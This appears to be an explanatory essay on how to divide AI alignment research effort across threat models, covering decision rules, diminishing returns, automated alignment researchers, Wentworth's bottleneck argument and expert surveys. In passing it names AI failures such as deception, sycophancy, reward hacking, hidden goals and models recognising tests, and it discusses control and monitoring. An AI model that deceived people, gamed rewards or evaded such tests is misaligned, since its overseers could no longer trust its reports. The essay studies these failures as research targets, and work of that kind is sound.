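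One condition is that copying a column shouldn't change the ranking, and both maximin and minimax regret meet it. Splitting misuse into three identical columns let safeguards overtake supervision on a simple average, but it doesn't change any row's worst payoff or largest regret, because repeating a number doesn't affect the minimum or maximum. This is an advantage when people disagree about how to divide up the dangers.

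Adding the column of zeros for harm from many systems together makes every row's worst payoff 0, so maximin ties all four and gives no recommendation. The minimax regret ranking stays the same because no choice would have done better in the new column, so every row has zero regret there. The expected value ranking also stays the same. If the new threat has a 10% probability and the others shrink in proportion, every total falls by a tenth.

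The ranking of existing research options under minimax regret can change when a new option is added. Suppose a group proposes a theoretical programme that would remove 9 points of risk under a sharp left turn and none under the other threat models.

| Research problem | Largest regret before | Regrets after | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model understanding | 4 | 4, 4, 8 | 8 |
| Misuse safeguards | 6 | 0, 6, 9 | 9 |
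| Better supervision | 5 | 5, 0, 9 | 9 |
| Theory of stable goals | 7 | 6, 7, 4 | 7 |
| New programme | – | 6, 7, 0 | 7 |

Before the new programme was proposed, model understanding had a maximum regret of 4 and the theory of stable goals had 7, so model understanding ranked higher under minimax regret. Now model understanding has 8 and the theory still has 7, so the ranking is reversed, although neither one's payoffs have changed. The new programme ties with the theory on maximum regret but dominates it, so a funder would presumably choose the new programme and might not mind the reversal.

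Suppose the new programme also makes models more useful to terrorists and so adds 3 points of risk under misuse. Its regret there is 9, so she rejects it. But the theory of stable goals now has the smallest maximum regret, at 7, so she switches to it from model understanding. This should concern her, because a proposal she has turned down caused the switch.

Under maximin and expected value, adding an option never changes how the existing options compare, a property decision theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Minimax regret lacks this property, and *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision* calls it a "non-starter" as a theory of rational decision for this reason alone.

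Defenders of minimax regret answer that the new option is relevant because it shows that much more could be achieved against a sharp left turn than anyone had thought, and regret measures how far each option falls short of what is achievable. Puppe and Schlag show that minimax regret does satisfy a weaker condition, which is that a new option can change the ranking of the old ones only if it is the single best option under some threat model. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats such reversals as the behaviour that identifies a person facing real ambiguity.

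That may describe people well, but it is less reassuring for a funder choosing among grant applications. The reversal in the table happens as soon as the promised payoff passes 8 points, so an applicant who exaggerates can change how the funder ranks two other teams. The funder can protect herself by considering only projects she believes somebody could carry out, but it is hard to be confident of that for research on a sharp left turn.

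Maximin also fails one of the conditions on Milnor's list. Puppe and Schlag use this condition, called independence, which roughly requires that a background risk affecting all options equally not change their order. Minimax regret satisfies it, but maximin does so only when the background risk is the same under every threat model, which is why the starting risks of 20%, 30% and 60% could reverse its choice. Neither rule meets every condition that looks reasonable, and which failure seems worse is partly a matter of taste.

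### Hidden probabilities

Bayesians, who represent uncertainty with probabilities and maximise expected value, have another objection. A funder who uses minimax regret still acts as if she had probabilities, but she hasn't chosen them. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* gives a simple example with two policies, where minimax regret leads to the same choice a Bayesian would make if she believed that the uncertain policy's true value lay at the midpoint of its possible range.

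For the invented table, the matching beliefs are 31% for misuse, 26% for gaming the measure and 43% for a sharp left turn. All three specialised problems then have an expected value of 2.14, compared with 1.83 for model understanding, so a Bayesian with these beliefs would accept the minimax-regret split. But few researchers would call a sharp left turn the most likely of the three threats, and the 43% isn't based on any evidence about AI. If the theory of stable goals had a value of 9 instead of 5, the matching probability of a sharp left turn would fall to 29%, even though how well researchers can counter a threat shouldn't affect how likely it is.

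A defender of minimax regret can reply that these numbers are a by-product of the arithmetic, not beliefs, and that she never claimed to know the probabilities. That is consistent, but she still puts 26% of the money into theory, where a colleague with ordinary probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 would put nothing.

The colleague's position is uncomfortable too, because she puts all of her money into better supervision and accepts a payoff of zero in the 20% of cases where a sharp left turn comes. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) notes that when payoffs grow in proportion to effort, a planner who maximises expected value generally has no reason to mix two options. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2009) finds that minimax regret recommends dividing a population in a large class of planning problems, so the rule's preference for mixtures doesn't depend on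 one convenient set of assumptions.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) proposes a compromise between the two camps. It gives each scenario a degree of membership in the list, instead of simply including or excluding it, and multiplies each regret by that degree. Suppose a group agrees that gaming the measure belongs fully in the table but is less sure about the other two threats, and gives each of those a membership of 0.5. The largest weighted regret is then 2.5 for better supervision and still 4 for model understanding, so supervision is the better choice. This holds whenever both memberships are below 0.8. A group that can't agree on probabilities might find it easier to agree on these rough weights, although they work much like probabilities and people could dispute them in much the same way.

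None of the rules helps with a danger that nobody has listed. Manski says that decision theory assumes the planner can list every possible state, and sets aside what philosophers call unconceived alternatives.

### Use in alignment research

Very little published work seems to apply maximin or minimax regret formally to the choice between alignment research problems. Alignment researchers often reason from the worst case, but usually within a single threat model. For example, they suppose that a misaligned model will search for gaps in its safeguards, so a safeguard that closes nine gaps out of ten may achieve almost nothing. This assumption affects a research problem's payoff under that threat model, but it doesn't determine how to weigh one threat model against another.

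The closest worked application is in climate policy, where several dozen groups run models that disagree and nobody has found a reliable way to tell which is best. Manski reports that he, Sanstad and DeCanio applied minimax regret to this problem in 2021. They treated each credible model as possibly correct and used an economic model to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Choosing between threat models has the same structure, but climate economists have models that produce at least rough numbers for the payoff table, and alignment researchers don't.

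A funder without such numbers could divide her money equally. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a result from finance for donors: when every option is about equally and highly uncertain, an even split comes close to maximising the minimum expected value. It counts doing nothing as another uncertain option, which should get only an equal share. In the invented table, an even split across the four problems has payoffs of 2.25, 2.75 and 1.5. Its worst payoff is better than the 1 that model understanding guarantees, but its largest regret, 4.25, is slightly worse than model understanding's 4.

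## Spreading effort across several problems versus choosing one broad problem

An equal split suits a funder who trusts none of her probabilities. The more common argument for dividing effort also applies to someone who assigns probabilities and maximises expected value. The argument is that nobody knows which threat model is true and each research problem has diminishing returns, so the field should hold a portfolio, dividing its people or money among several problems. Diminishing returns here means that the tenth team working on a problem adds less than the first.

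The case for spreading effort rests mostly on diminishing returns, because uncertainty alone doesn't justify it. When payoffs grew in proportion to effort, the funder with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 put everything into better supervision. With diminishing returns, she would divide her money even if she were certain of the threat. Suppose she knew that the danger was models gaming the measure, and that the value of work on a problem grew with the square root of the effort. The payoffs in that column are 7 for supervision, 3 for model understanding, 1 for safeguards and 0 for the theory of stable goals, so her best division is about 83% for supervision, 15% for model understanding and 2% for safeguards. Uncertainty about the threat only changes these proportions and adds a share for the theory of stable goals.

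The case for spreading effort also has an unstated premise that a small amount of effort on a problem achieves something. If a problem needs a dozen people before it produces any result, assigning two people to it wastes their time.

### Why an altruist diversifies

People often compare a research portfolio to a financial one, but an investor diversifies for a different reason. Her returns don't diminish, since her second thousand dollars in a company's shares earns the same as her first. But each extra dollar matters less to her the more she has, so losing her savings would hurt her more than doubling them would help. She therefore accepts a lower average return in exchange for a smaller chance of ruin.

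An altruist trying to prevent a catastrophe has no reason to accept a smaller expected reduction in risk in exchange for a more predictable one. Cutting the risk from 30% to 29% is worth as much to her as cutting it from 12% to 11%, so she is risk-neutral and cares only about the average number of percentage points removed. She divides effort among several problems only because each additional researcher contributes less to a crowded problem.

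An investor with modest savings should hold shares in many companies, but a small donor should usually give everything to one project. Her donation is too small to use up that project's best opportunities, and the portfolio that matters to her is the whole field's, including everyone else's donations.

The best division of a whole field's effort can be calculated from the expected values in the invented table, which were 2.3 for model understanding, 2.3 for misuse safeguards, 3.8 for better supervision and 1.0 for the theory of stable goals. Suppose that giving a share x of the effort to a problem with expected value v yields v√x, and that the payoffs from different problems add up. A little more effort then adds v/(2√x) per unit. In the best division this figure is the same for every problem, because otherwise the field could gain by moving people from one to another. So x is proportional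 to v², which gives about 55% of the effort to supervision, 20% each to model understanding and misuse safeguards, and 4% to the theory of stable goals. The expected value is 5.1 points, compared with 3.8 for putting all the effort into supervision.

Model understanding and misuse safeguards get the same share because the formula uses only their total points. Model understanding helps under all three threat models, while misuse safeguards get 1.8 of their 2.3 points from misuse, but breadth counts only as far as it raises the expected value. The broad problem got nothing when returns were constant and the funder could divide her money. Diminishing returns help it, but they also help every other problem that would otherwise get nothing. Hedging is therefore a poor reason for everyone to work on interpretability, because the field would then not be diversified.

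### Problems of unknown difficulty

The square root is only a convenient curve. In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a reason to expect a different curve for research.

He considers problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten. Writing down a concrete description of human values is one of his examples. In his model each problem has a threshold. Spending less than the threshold achieves nothing, and reaching it solves the problem completely. If the threshold lies somewhere between x and y, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it, the chance of success after spending z is

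log(z/x) / log(y/x).

If a theory of stable goals could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely, the first 100 researcher-years bring a 25% chance of success, and the next 25% takes another 900. So expected returns diminish even though the result is all or nothing.

Cotton-Barratt names cases where this fails. If a problem includes a predictable task that takes 1,000 units of effort, nobody can solve it with 500, and much of the chance of success may come just after the 1,000th unit. Spreading people thinly is therefore a mistake in a programme that needs years of tool-building before it can produce any results.

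Where the formula holds, an extra unit of effort on a problem adds v/x, the problem's expected value divided by the effort already spent on it. The best split therefore gives each problem effort in proportion to its expected value, not to the square of that value.

| Research problem | Expected value | Share with square-root returns | Share with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model understanding | 2.3 | 20% | 24% |
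| Misuse safeguards | 2.3 | 20% | 24% |
| Better supervision | 3.8 | 55% | 40% |
| Theory of stable goals | 1.0 | 4% | 11% |

The choice of curve nearly triples the share for theory, and nobody has good evidence about which curve alignment research follows.

### One person's choice

A person choosing a career has to ask what her work would add to what others already do. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt puts the value of an extra unit of resources at kB/z, where B is the benefit of solving the problem, k is its tractability, and z is the amount already spent on it. Suppose a field of 100 researchers has taken the advice to do broad work, and the four problems are equally tractable.

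| Research problem | Expected value | Researchers now | Relative value of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model understanding | 2.3 | 60 | 0.04 |
| Misuse safeguards | 2.3 | 20 | 0.12 |
| Better supervision | 3.8 | 18 | 0.21 |
| Theory of stable goals | 1.0 | 2 | 0.50 |

The newcomer should choose theory because hardly anyone works on it, even though it has the lowest expected value of the four problems. Model understanding is the worst choice. But only about three newcomers should choose theory, because once five people work on it, one more adds 0.20, and supervision is the better choice.

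Skill can outweigh these differences. Someone who would be three times as productive in supervision as in theory should choose supervision, but she would have to be about 13 times as productive in model understanding as in theory to choose model understanding. The ranking also depends on the shape of the returns curve. With square-root returns, supervision is the best choice for the first newcomer and theory is second.

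Cotton-Barratt finds that guesses about a problem's difficulty matter less than one might expect. If the hardest plausible version of a problem would take a million times the effort spent so far, instead of a hundred times, further work is still worth about a third as much. This doesn't hold for problems that are probably impossible or that nobody could solve soon, and a critic of agent theory might put the field in either group.

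His calculation for a field with several funders assumes that the others won't react when a new one enters. He points out that they might, because new work can draw more people into an area or persuade them that it already gets enough attention.

### Covering assumptions and levels of difficulty

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argues that different teams should work under different assumptions because that makes it more likely that at least some of them will be right. The main assumption she discusses is how closely future systems will resemble current ones. Researchers who expect a close resemblance test the safety of current systems, and those who don't tend to do theory. Other assumptions concern whether to specify a concept such as harm directly or have a system learn it from human feedback, and whether a general AI will be one unified agent or many separately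 trained parts.

She thinks a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the space of reasonable assumptions. She calls the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work somewhat controversial but quite useful, because it relies on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also mentions the idea of grantmakers filtering proposals for quality and then holding a lottery, which resembles drawing lots for specialisms.

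Coverage is a reasonable stand-in for neglectedness, but it leaves out importance and tractability. An assumption may lack researchers because most people think it is false, or because nobody knows how to make progress under it. Limiting coverage to "reasonable" assumptions has to exclude such cases, and researchers disagree about which ones they are. The map of assumptions also goes out of date. Krakovna's examples of AI systems were mostly reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, and none was a large language model, though she did warn researchers to look out for unknown unknowns.

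A second proposal divides researchers according to how hard alignment might be, much as Anthropic's 2023 *Core views* distinguishes three scenarios. If there is a 75% chance that alignment is hard, a 20% chance that it is easy and a 5% chance that it solves itself, then 75% of the work should go to the hard case. The reasoning is that one approach may be enough for the difficulty we actually face, and it would be foolish if nobody had tried it because some researchers thought it doomed and others thought it excessive.

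If returns to effort are logarithmic, effort should be split in proportion to probability, as long as a solution is equally valuable and equally tractable at each level of difficulty. If returns follow a square root, the hard case should get about 93% of the effort and the easy case about 7%. Under either assumption, the world where alignment solves itself should get no effort, rather than 5%, because research changes nothing there. Each level should be weighted by its probability multiplied by the difference that work makes at that level.

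The difficulty levels also overlap, because a method that works when alignment is very hard should also work when it is easy. Research on the hard case could therefore pay off in 95% of these worlds, not just 75%. The hard case would then be an unusual kind of broad problem, one that covers many difficulty levels because it is ambitious. But a solution to the hardest version may arrive too late to help, and some people who could make progress on an easier version would make none on the hardest. So the case for easier work depends heavily on how much time is left.

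### Dividing effort between early and late AI

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares safety research aimed at AI that arrives soon, within two decades, with research aimed at AI that arrives in the five decades after that. His first model multiplies three ratios:

value of soon / value of later = (p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total effort that people will have put in by the time they need a solution. The last ratio favours the early scenario because later generations can't work on it.

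The median estimates he collected from colleagues were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on early AI is about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI, even though the colleagues thought early AI much less likely. His second model assumes that work done today attracts more work in the future, and it gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which favours the later scenario.

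The individual estimates varied widely. In the first model, using the lowest figure for each ratio gives about 0.12, and using the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the two kinds of work were of similar value and that people might be neglecting the early scenario. The probabilities are now out of date, since Shah and colleagues consider very powerful AI plausible by 2030. If the first ratio were 1 and the others hadn't changed, both models would favour work on early AI, but the amount of that work has presumably grown too.

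He suggests that this may favour working on the two scenarios separately over searching for one strategy that handles both well. That counts against choosing one broad problem, at least where the broad strategy would be mediocre in both scenarios.

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) revisits the question with a much wider distribution. His median date for transformative AI, roughly AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He wants governments and academics to hedge more against early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it.

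Ord gives the example of a book that takes five years to have an effect. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field or doing foundational research. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. In favor of direct safety work now, he adds that such work is probably more neglected than it will be later.

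The 80% figure depends on Ord's own forecast. He reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On that forecast, a five-year project begun in 2026 would keep less than half its value. In an earlier essay, Ord argued that people far from a danger can't see clearly which direct work will matter, so he recommended more work on setting the field's direction and helping it grow over the following decade, which has now passed.

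### Automated researchers

These calculations assume that researchers are scarce, which may soon stop being true for some problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and submitted it for scoring. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. On a test the agents never saw, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.

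The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on each, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150.

The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine those methods.

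Cheap agents affect the best allocation of money and people differently. Suppose they cut the cost of an hour of supervision research to about a thirty-eighth of what it was, and other research costs stay the same. With logarithmic returns, supervision's best share of the money stays at 40%, because the lower price raises the total achieved but not the value of an extra dollar. With square-root returns, the share rises from 55% to about 98%. The effect on people is clearer. If agents did the work of another 200 people on supervision in the field of 100, the relative value of one more person there would fall from 0.21 to about 0.02, below even the value for model understanding.

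If agents can do well-specified research, people should move to the work agents can't do. Wen, Qiu and colleagues hoped for this shift in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026. They wrote that every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on vaguer, riskier bets that need human judgement, and they expected designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck. Their agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, and closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct labels. Methods that two of the researchers had tuned for a week closed 23%. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

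Automation won't reach every row of the payoff table equally, because agents need a score they can try to improve. Jailbreaks and reward hacking have benchmarks, but a sharp left turn has none. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work against when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. Their study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its later title limits the claim to well-characterised failures. Anthropic notes in its summary that nobody checked whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. If the results hold up, a human newcomer has relatively more reason to work on the theory of stable goals, though the problem is no more tractable than before.

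Using many agents also does not by itself diversify the research. In the August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Wen and colleagues saw the same narrowing. They found that giving each agent a different, loosely described direction prevented it and improved the results. Chen and colleagues gave their agents specific ideas from human researchers and saw no improvement. These findings may be compatible, since Wen's group also found that specific ideas fixed in advance worked much worse than loose directions.

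Spreading effort across several problems still requires someone to choose them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists dividing resources between research directions among the tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training agents to please human judges on such a task would teach them the judges' mistakes. The paper also warns that agents with the same weights and training data may make correlated errors, so a field that assigns agents to ten problems could be less diversified than its budget suggests.

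## Problems that block many plans at once

The case for a broad problem has so far depended on how much risk it removes under each threat model, and nobody has good estimates of that. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of alignment, defends broad problems without relying on such estimates. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), he advises researchers to look for robust bottlenecks, the subproblems that block many different plans. He recommends these problems because he thinks they are the most likely to lie on whatever path turns out to work, not out of caution.

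### An amplifier in 1940

Wentworth contrasts an American high-school student who wants to be a doctor with someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier, a device that strengthens an electrical signal without vacuum tubes. The student knows the steps, from college to medical school to residency, and can carry them out. The inventor has no known steps to follow. Nobody has built such an amplifier, the available theories don't work, and when the early attempts fail it isn't obvious which assumption was wrong.

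He thinks the second person should write several plans, treat each as a forecast of how the work might go, and then tackle whatever blocks most of them. In 1940 he would have found ways to build prototypes quickly, even from strange materials, and to see the fields, charges and conductivity inside them. When a result looked odd, he would have worked out which variables he had to control to reproduce it. He suggests this might have drawn attention to very pure silicon, dopants (added impurities), or the surfaces where different materials meet, all of which turned out to matter. The example is easier in hindsight because he knows which path worked.

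Wentworth argues that a subproblem which blocks many known plans under many assumptions will probably also block the plan people eventually have to use, even if that plan is unknown today. This argument is meant to cover possibilities that nobody has thought of, which Manski's decision rules set aside.

Suppose someone starts with no idea what fraction of workable plans need a certain subproblem solved, then examines n plans at random and finds that every one needs it. Laplace's formula gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next plan needs it too. With five plans, that is 6/7, or about 86%. But people don't draw plans at random. If the five are variations on one idea, they are closer to a single draw, and the chance is nearer 2/3.

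### Why Wentworth works on abstraction

Wentworth's own candidate is abstraction. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) he asks which structures in an environment a wide variety of learning systems would come to use as concepts, and how to find those concepts inside a trained network. His standard example is a box of gas. The molecules collide chaotically, so any small uncertainty about their motion grows until the details are useless for prediction. Only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, remain useful, even to a superintelligence. If many concepts are like this, an AI and its developers should end up sharing them.

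In the plan Wentworth considers most typical, researchers would use interpretability to find a good goal among a model's internal concepts, then rewrite the model's internals so that it pursues that goal. They would need a reliable translation between the model's concepts and their own. Researchers often choose a convenient unit, such as a single neuron, and find that it responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because they choose the units instead of discovering them, and that a theory of abstraction would specify what to look for.

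Researchers who prefer agent theory face the same obstacle. For example, a mathematical test might need to find anything in a simulation of physics that reliably copies itself, as a bacterium does. The copies won't match atom for atom, so the test needs a definition of when two things are the same kind of thing. Wentworth estimates that this definition is about 80% of the problem.

His goals have changed more than his research. He originally planned to aim an AI at human values. By October 2022, after reading Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, he thought corrigibility (roughly, letting people correct or shut down a system) was probably a better target. He kept working on abstraction because both targets needed it, and he counted that overlap in favour of his method. The overlap is weak evidence, since both plans came from the same person and both required finding a target among a model's concepts.

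Most of the work in 2023 and 2024 went into "natural latents", a mathematical account of information that an observer can recover from many separate parts of a system and that explains how those parts are related. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth calls them a major foothold but says he is now mainly looking for the next one. A researcher might use natural latents to find which variables belong in a law about gases or circuits, but they give little help in finding the law itself. He understands much less about how trained networks come to represent their surroundings. The overall plan has barely changed, as one would expect if the bottleneck is robust, but also if it is mistaken and no result has yet exposed the mistake.

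### Where the argument could fail

The argument depends on a representative list of plans, but Wentworth's list leaves out plans he has already rejected. He describes abstraction as the most robust bottleneck for plans that are "not-otherwise-doomed", and he thinks half a dozen common ideas that don't seem to need it are all doomed. If four of ten plans need a theory of abstraction and he rejects five of the other six, the share that need it rises from 40% to 80%. The claim of robustness therefore depends on his reasons for rejecting plans. A researcher who works on AI control, which doesn't depend on understanding a model's concepts, would keep several plans that he rejects.

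Plans that share a bottleneck may also share a mistaken assumption. Wentworth's plans assume that precise concepts of agency and abstraction exist. A comment under *The Plan − 2023 Version* argues that if goals and agency are instead loose summaries of billions of partly independent causes, produced in ways that depend on history, then looking for a concept as precise as pressure seems rather hopeless. The commenter suspects that precise concepts can be found anyway. A reply to the 2025 update raises a narrower worry that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI might not share them. If either worry is right, interpretability and agent theory could fail together, and having both on the list would offer less protection than it appears to.

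Wentworth's best evidence for precise concepts comes from information theory. If engineers try to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio by requiring that the signal have zero correlation with anything inside, an eavesdropper could still find a subtler statistical pattern. If they instead require zero mutual information, a stricter measure of dependence, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the inside from the signal. This shows that some concepts have definitions that hold up against an adversary, but not that "what people want" is one of them.

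A third doubt is whether anyone can solve the bottleneck before choosing a plan. Different plans need different amounts of accuracy, and Wentworth's answer is that an approximate theory is good enough as long as the approximation holds everywhere. Suppose a system maximises a stated goal V that never differs by more than ε from what people actually want, U. If the system picks option x and people would have liked y best, then

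U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

If a proxy goal is always within ε of the true goal, optimizing the proxy gives a result at most 2ε worse than the best one available. The loss can be much larger when the two goals match in ordinary cases but differ in unusual ones, as when Soviet planners judged a factory by the number of nails it made and it produced useless thumbtacks.

A theory that good would serve any of Wentworth's plans, but developing it is the most demanding version of the problem. A team that only wants to detect requests about pathogens could stop much earlier. Even Wentworth adjusted some details when he changed targets, paying slightly less attention to the mathematical form of values and slightly more to the structure of systems that pursue them.

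### Needed by many plans, enough for none

Plans that share a bottleneck can still fail after it is solved. Suppose five plans each need a theory of abstraction and one further breakthrough that has a 10% chance. Without the theory, all five fail. With it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) if the five breakthroughs are independent, but only 10% if all five plans need the same one. Five plans are blocked in both cases, so a researcher can't tell which case she is in by counting them. Solving a problem that is the only obstacle to a single plan would be worth more than the theory in either case.

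The number of plans a problem blocks also doesn't show which threats those plans address. Wentworth's plans are meant to give a powerful system the right goal, and none of them would stop someone from using an obedient model to make a weapon.

### Whether researchers converge

Wentworth proposes a check that doesn't rely on his own list of plans. If a bottleneck is real, people who start from different agendas should run into it as they make progress. In the 2022 essay he reports that Christiano and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant had both moved towards abstraction and related questions within about a year. That is some evidence, but it comes from three theorists in a small community, and Wentworth himself judged that their problems were alike.

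Later growth has been modest. The *Natural abstractions* entry in Shallow Review's 2025 survey of agendas estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 people work on the topic full time. It lists work by Wentworth, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, and a paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues on the idea that different AI models come to represent the world in similar ways. The small headcount doesn't refute the claim, since people can discover that they need a theory and still not work on it.

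Agreement among researchers about which problems matter is only impressive if they disagreed about the threats to begin with. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) found that they did. The survey went to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020, and 75 replied. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, they gave a probability to each of five scenarios and to "other". The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for "other", but for every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave no more than 10% to at least three scenarios. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

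These answers predate ChatGPT, and at least one respondent was unsure which catastrophes to count. They also concern threats, not which research would help. But 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the best-known scenario, a single hostile superintelligence taking over, since they entered the field. This supports Wentworth's preference for problems that still matter after researchers change their minds.

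*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings of 105 research areas by 53 of the 515 researchers invited to take part. The survey was conducted with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents scored each area's importance from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed that solving it would significantly reduce the risk of harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion. They scored its tractability by whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The survey ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores.

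Six of the top ten areas involve better evaluation of dangerous capabilities, though areas were often rated by very few people. Forecasting new capabilities as models grow ranked first, but only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. If one of the three had answered 4 instead of 5, it would have fallen to third. Detecting hidden capabilities has firmer support, with 16 raters and averages of 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Evaluation methodology also has firmer support, with 14 raters for importance, 15 for tractability and the second-lowest variance of any area.

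Abstraction did worse in the survey, where the closest entry, on the foundations of interpretability, isn't among the 15 most promising areas. Eliciting latent knowledge, a problem associated with Christiano about how to get a model to report what it internally knows, scored 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability. The survey isn't a fair test of Wentworth's ideas, because its two-year, $10 million question puts slow foundational work at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

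The survey is also a weak test of convergence on any problem. Respondents rated only fields they knew, so a high score for evaluation, for example, may mean that evaluation specialists think highly of their own field. All but one of the 53 respondents found some area both important and tractable, but that could happen even if each of them favoured their own work. The survey was run only once, so it can't show whether researchers are moving from one agenda towards another.

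According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a wider group of more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A committee of eight drafted the document from existing research agendas, several of them written by the same companies. The committee then revised it over several rounds of comments to bring out points of broad consensus. The document covers assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

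Almost any technical safety project fits one of those areas, so a person who expects misuse and a person who expects scheming can both sign without changing their minds. Participants didn't have to rank the topics or say which they would drop. The process could show that they found every listed topic acceptable, but not that the same problems block their different plans.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) sorts priorities under seven headings, from cyberattacks and biological weapons to child safety and loss of control, and then lists the directions that recur under all of them. The list consists of agreed risk thresholds, secure infrastructure for outside evaluators, safety practices within organisations, shared reporting of incidents, and hardware that lets a company prove it is keeping its commitments, but it does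 not include interpretability or abstraction.

Such agreement is robust if one solution would satisfy everybody who signed, and merely vague if not. "Evaluation" does badly by this standard. For cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues want harder tests of offensive skill. For biological weapons, they want studies of how much a model helps an attacker, and for loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model recognises them. A solution to one of these could leave the others unsolved. Secure infrastructure does better, because a biologist and a researcher looking for hidden goals could use the same protected access to a company's model. But Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so in those cases the obstacle was that developers had not used them.

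## Interpretability as a broadly useful problem

Many alignment plans depend on interpretability, although the 2026 Singapore list of shared priorities leaves it out. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, and all 11 need tools for looking inside a model. Christiano and Yudkowsky, who disagree on most other questions about alignment, have both called the research worthwhile. By Wentworth's test, interpretability is therefore a good candidate for a robust bottleneck.

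People can mean different projects by "interpretability." The ambitious project is to reverse engineer a network completely, understanding it well enough for its developers to certify that it has no hidden goals. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, has suggested that success could mean explaining every connection in the network, for example why a wheel detector feeds into the bottom part of a car detector, or rewriting the whole network by hand using only a theory of how it works.

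The more modest goal of interpretability is to build partial tools that strengthen other safety work, such as tests and monitors, even if most of the network is still not understood.

### Features, autoencoders, probes and steering vectors

For each word a language model processes, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers called activations. A concept usually seems to correspond to a direction, a particular pattern across the whole list, which researchers call a **feature**. Most single numbers don't stand for one concept, though researchers once hoped they would. Networks appear to store many more features than the list has numbers. They can do this because only a few features are active at a time, so the directions can overlap a little without much confusion. This is called superposition, and it is why single neurons are poor units to study.

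A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It converts the activations h into a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds h from f using a table of directions D. Training minimises

‖h − Df‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each direction in D is a candidate feature. Researchers label it by looking at the text that activates it, without having to decide beforehand which concepts to look for.

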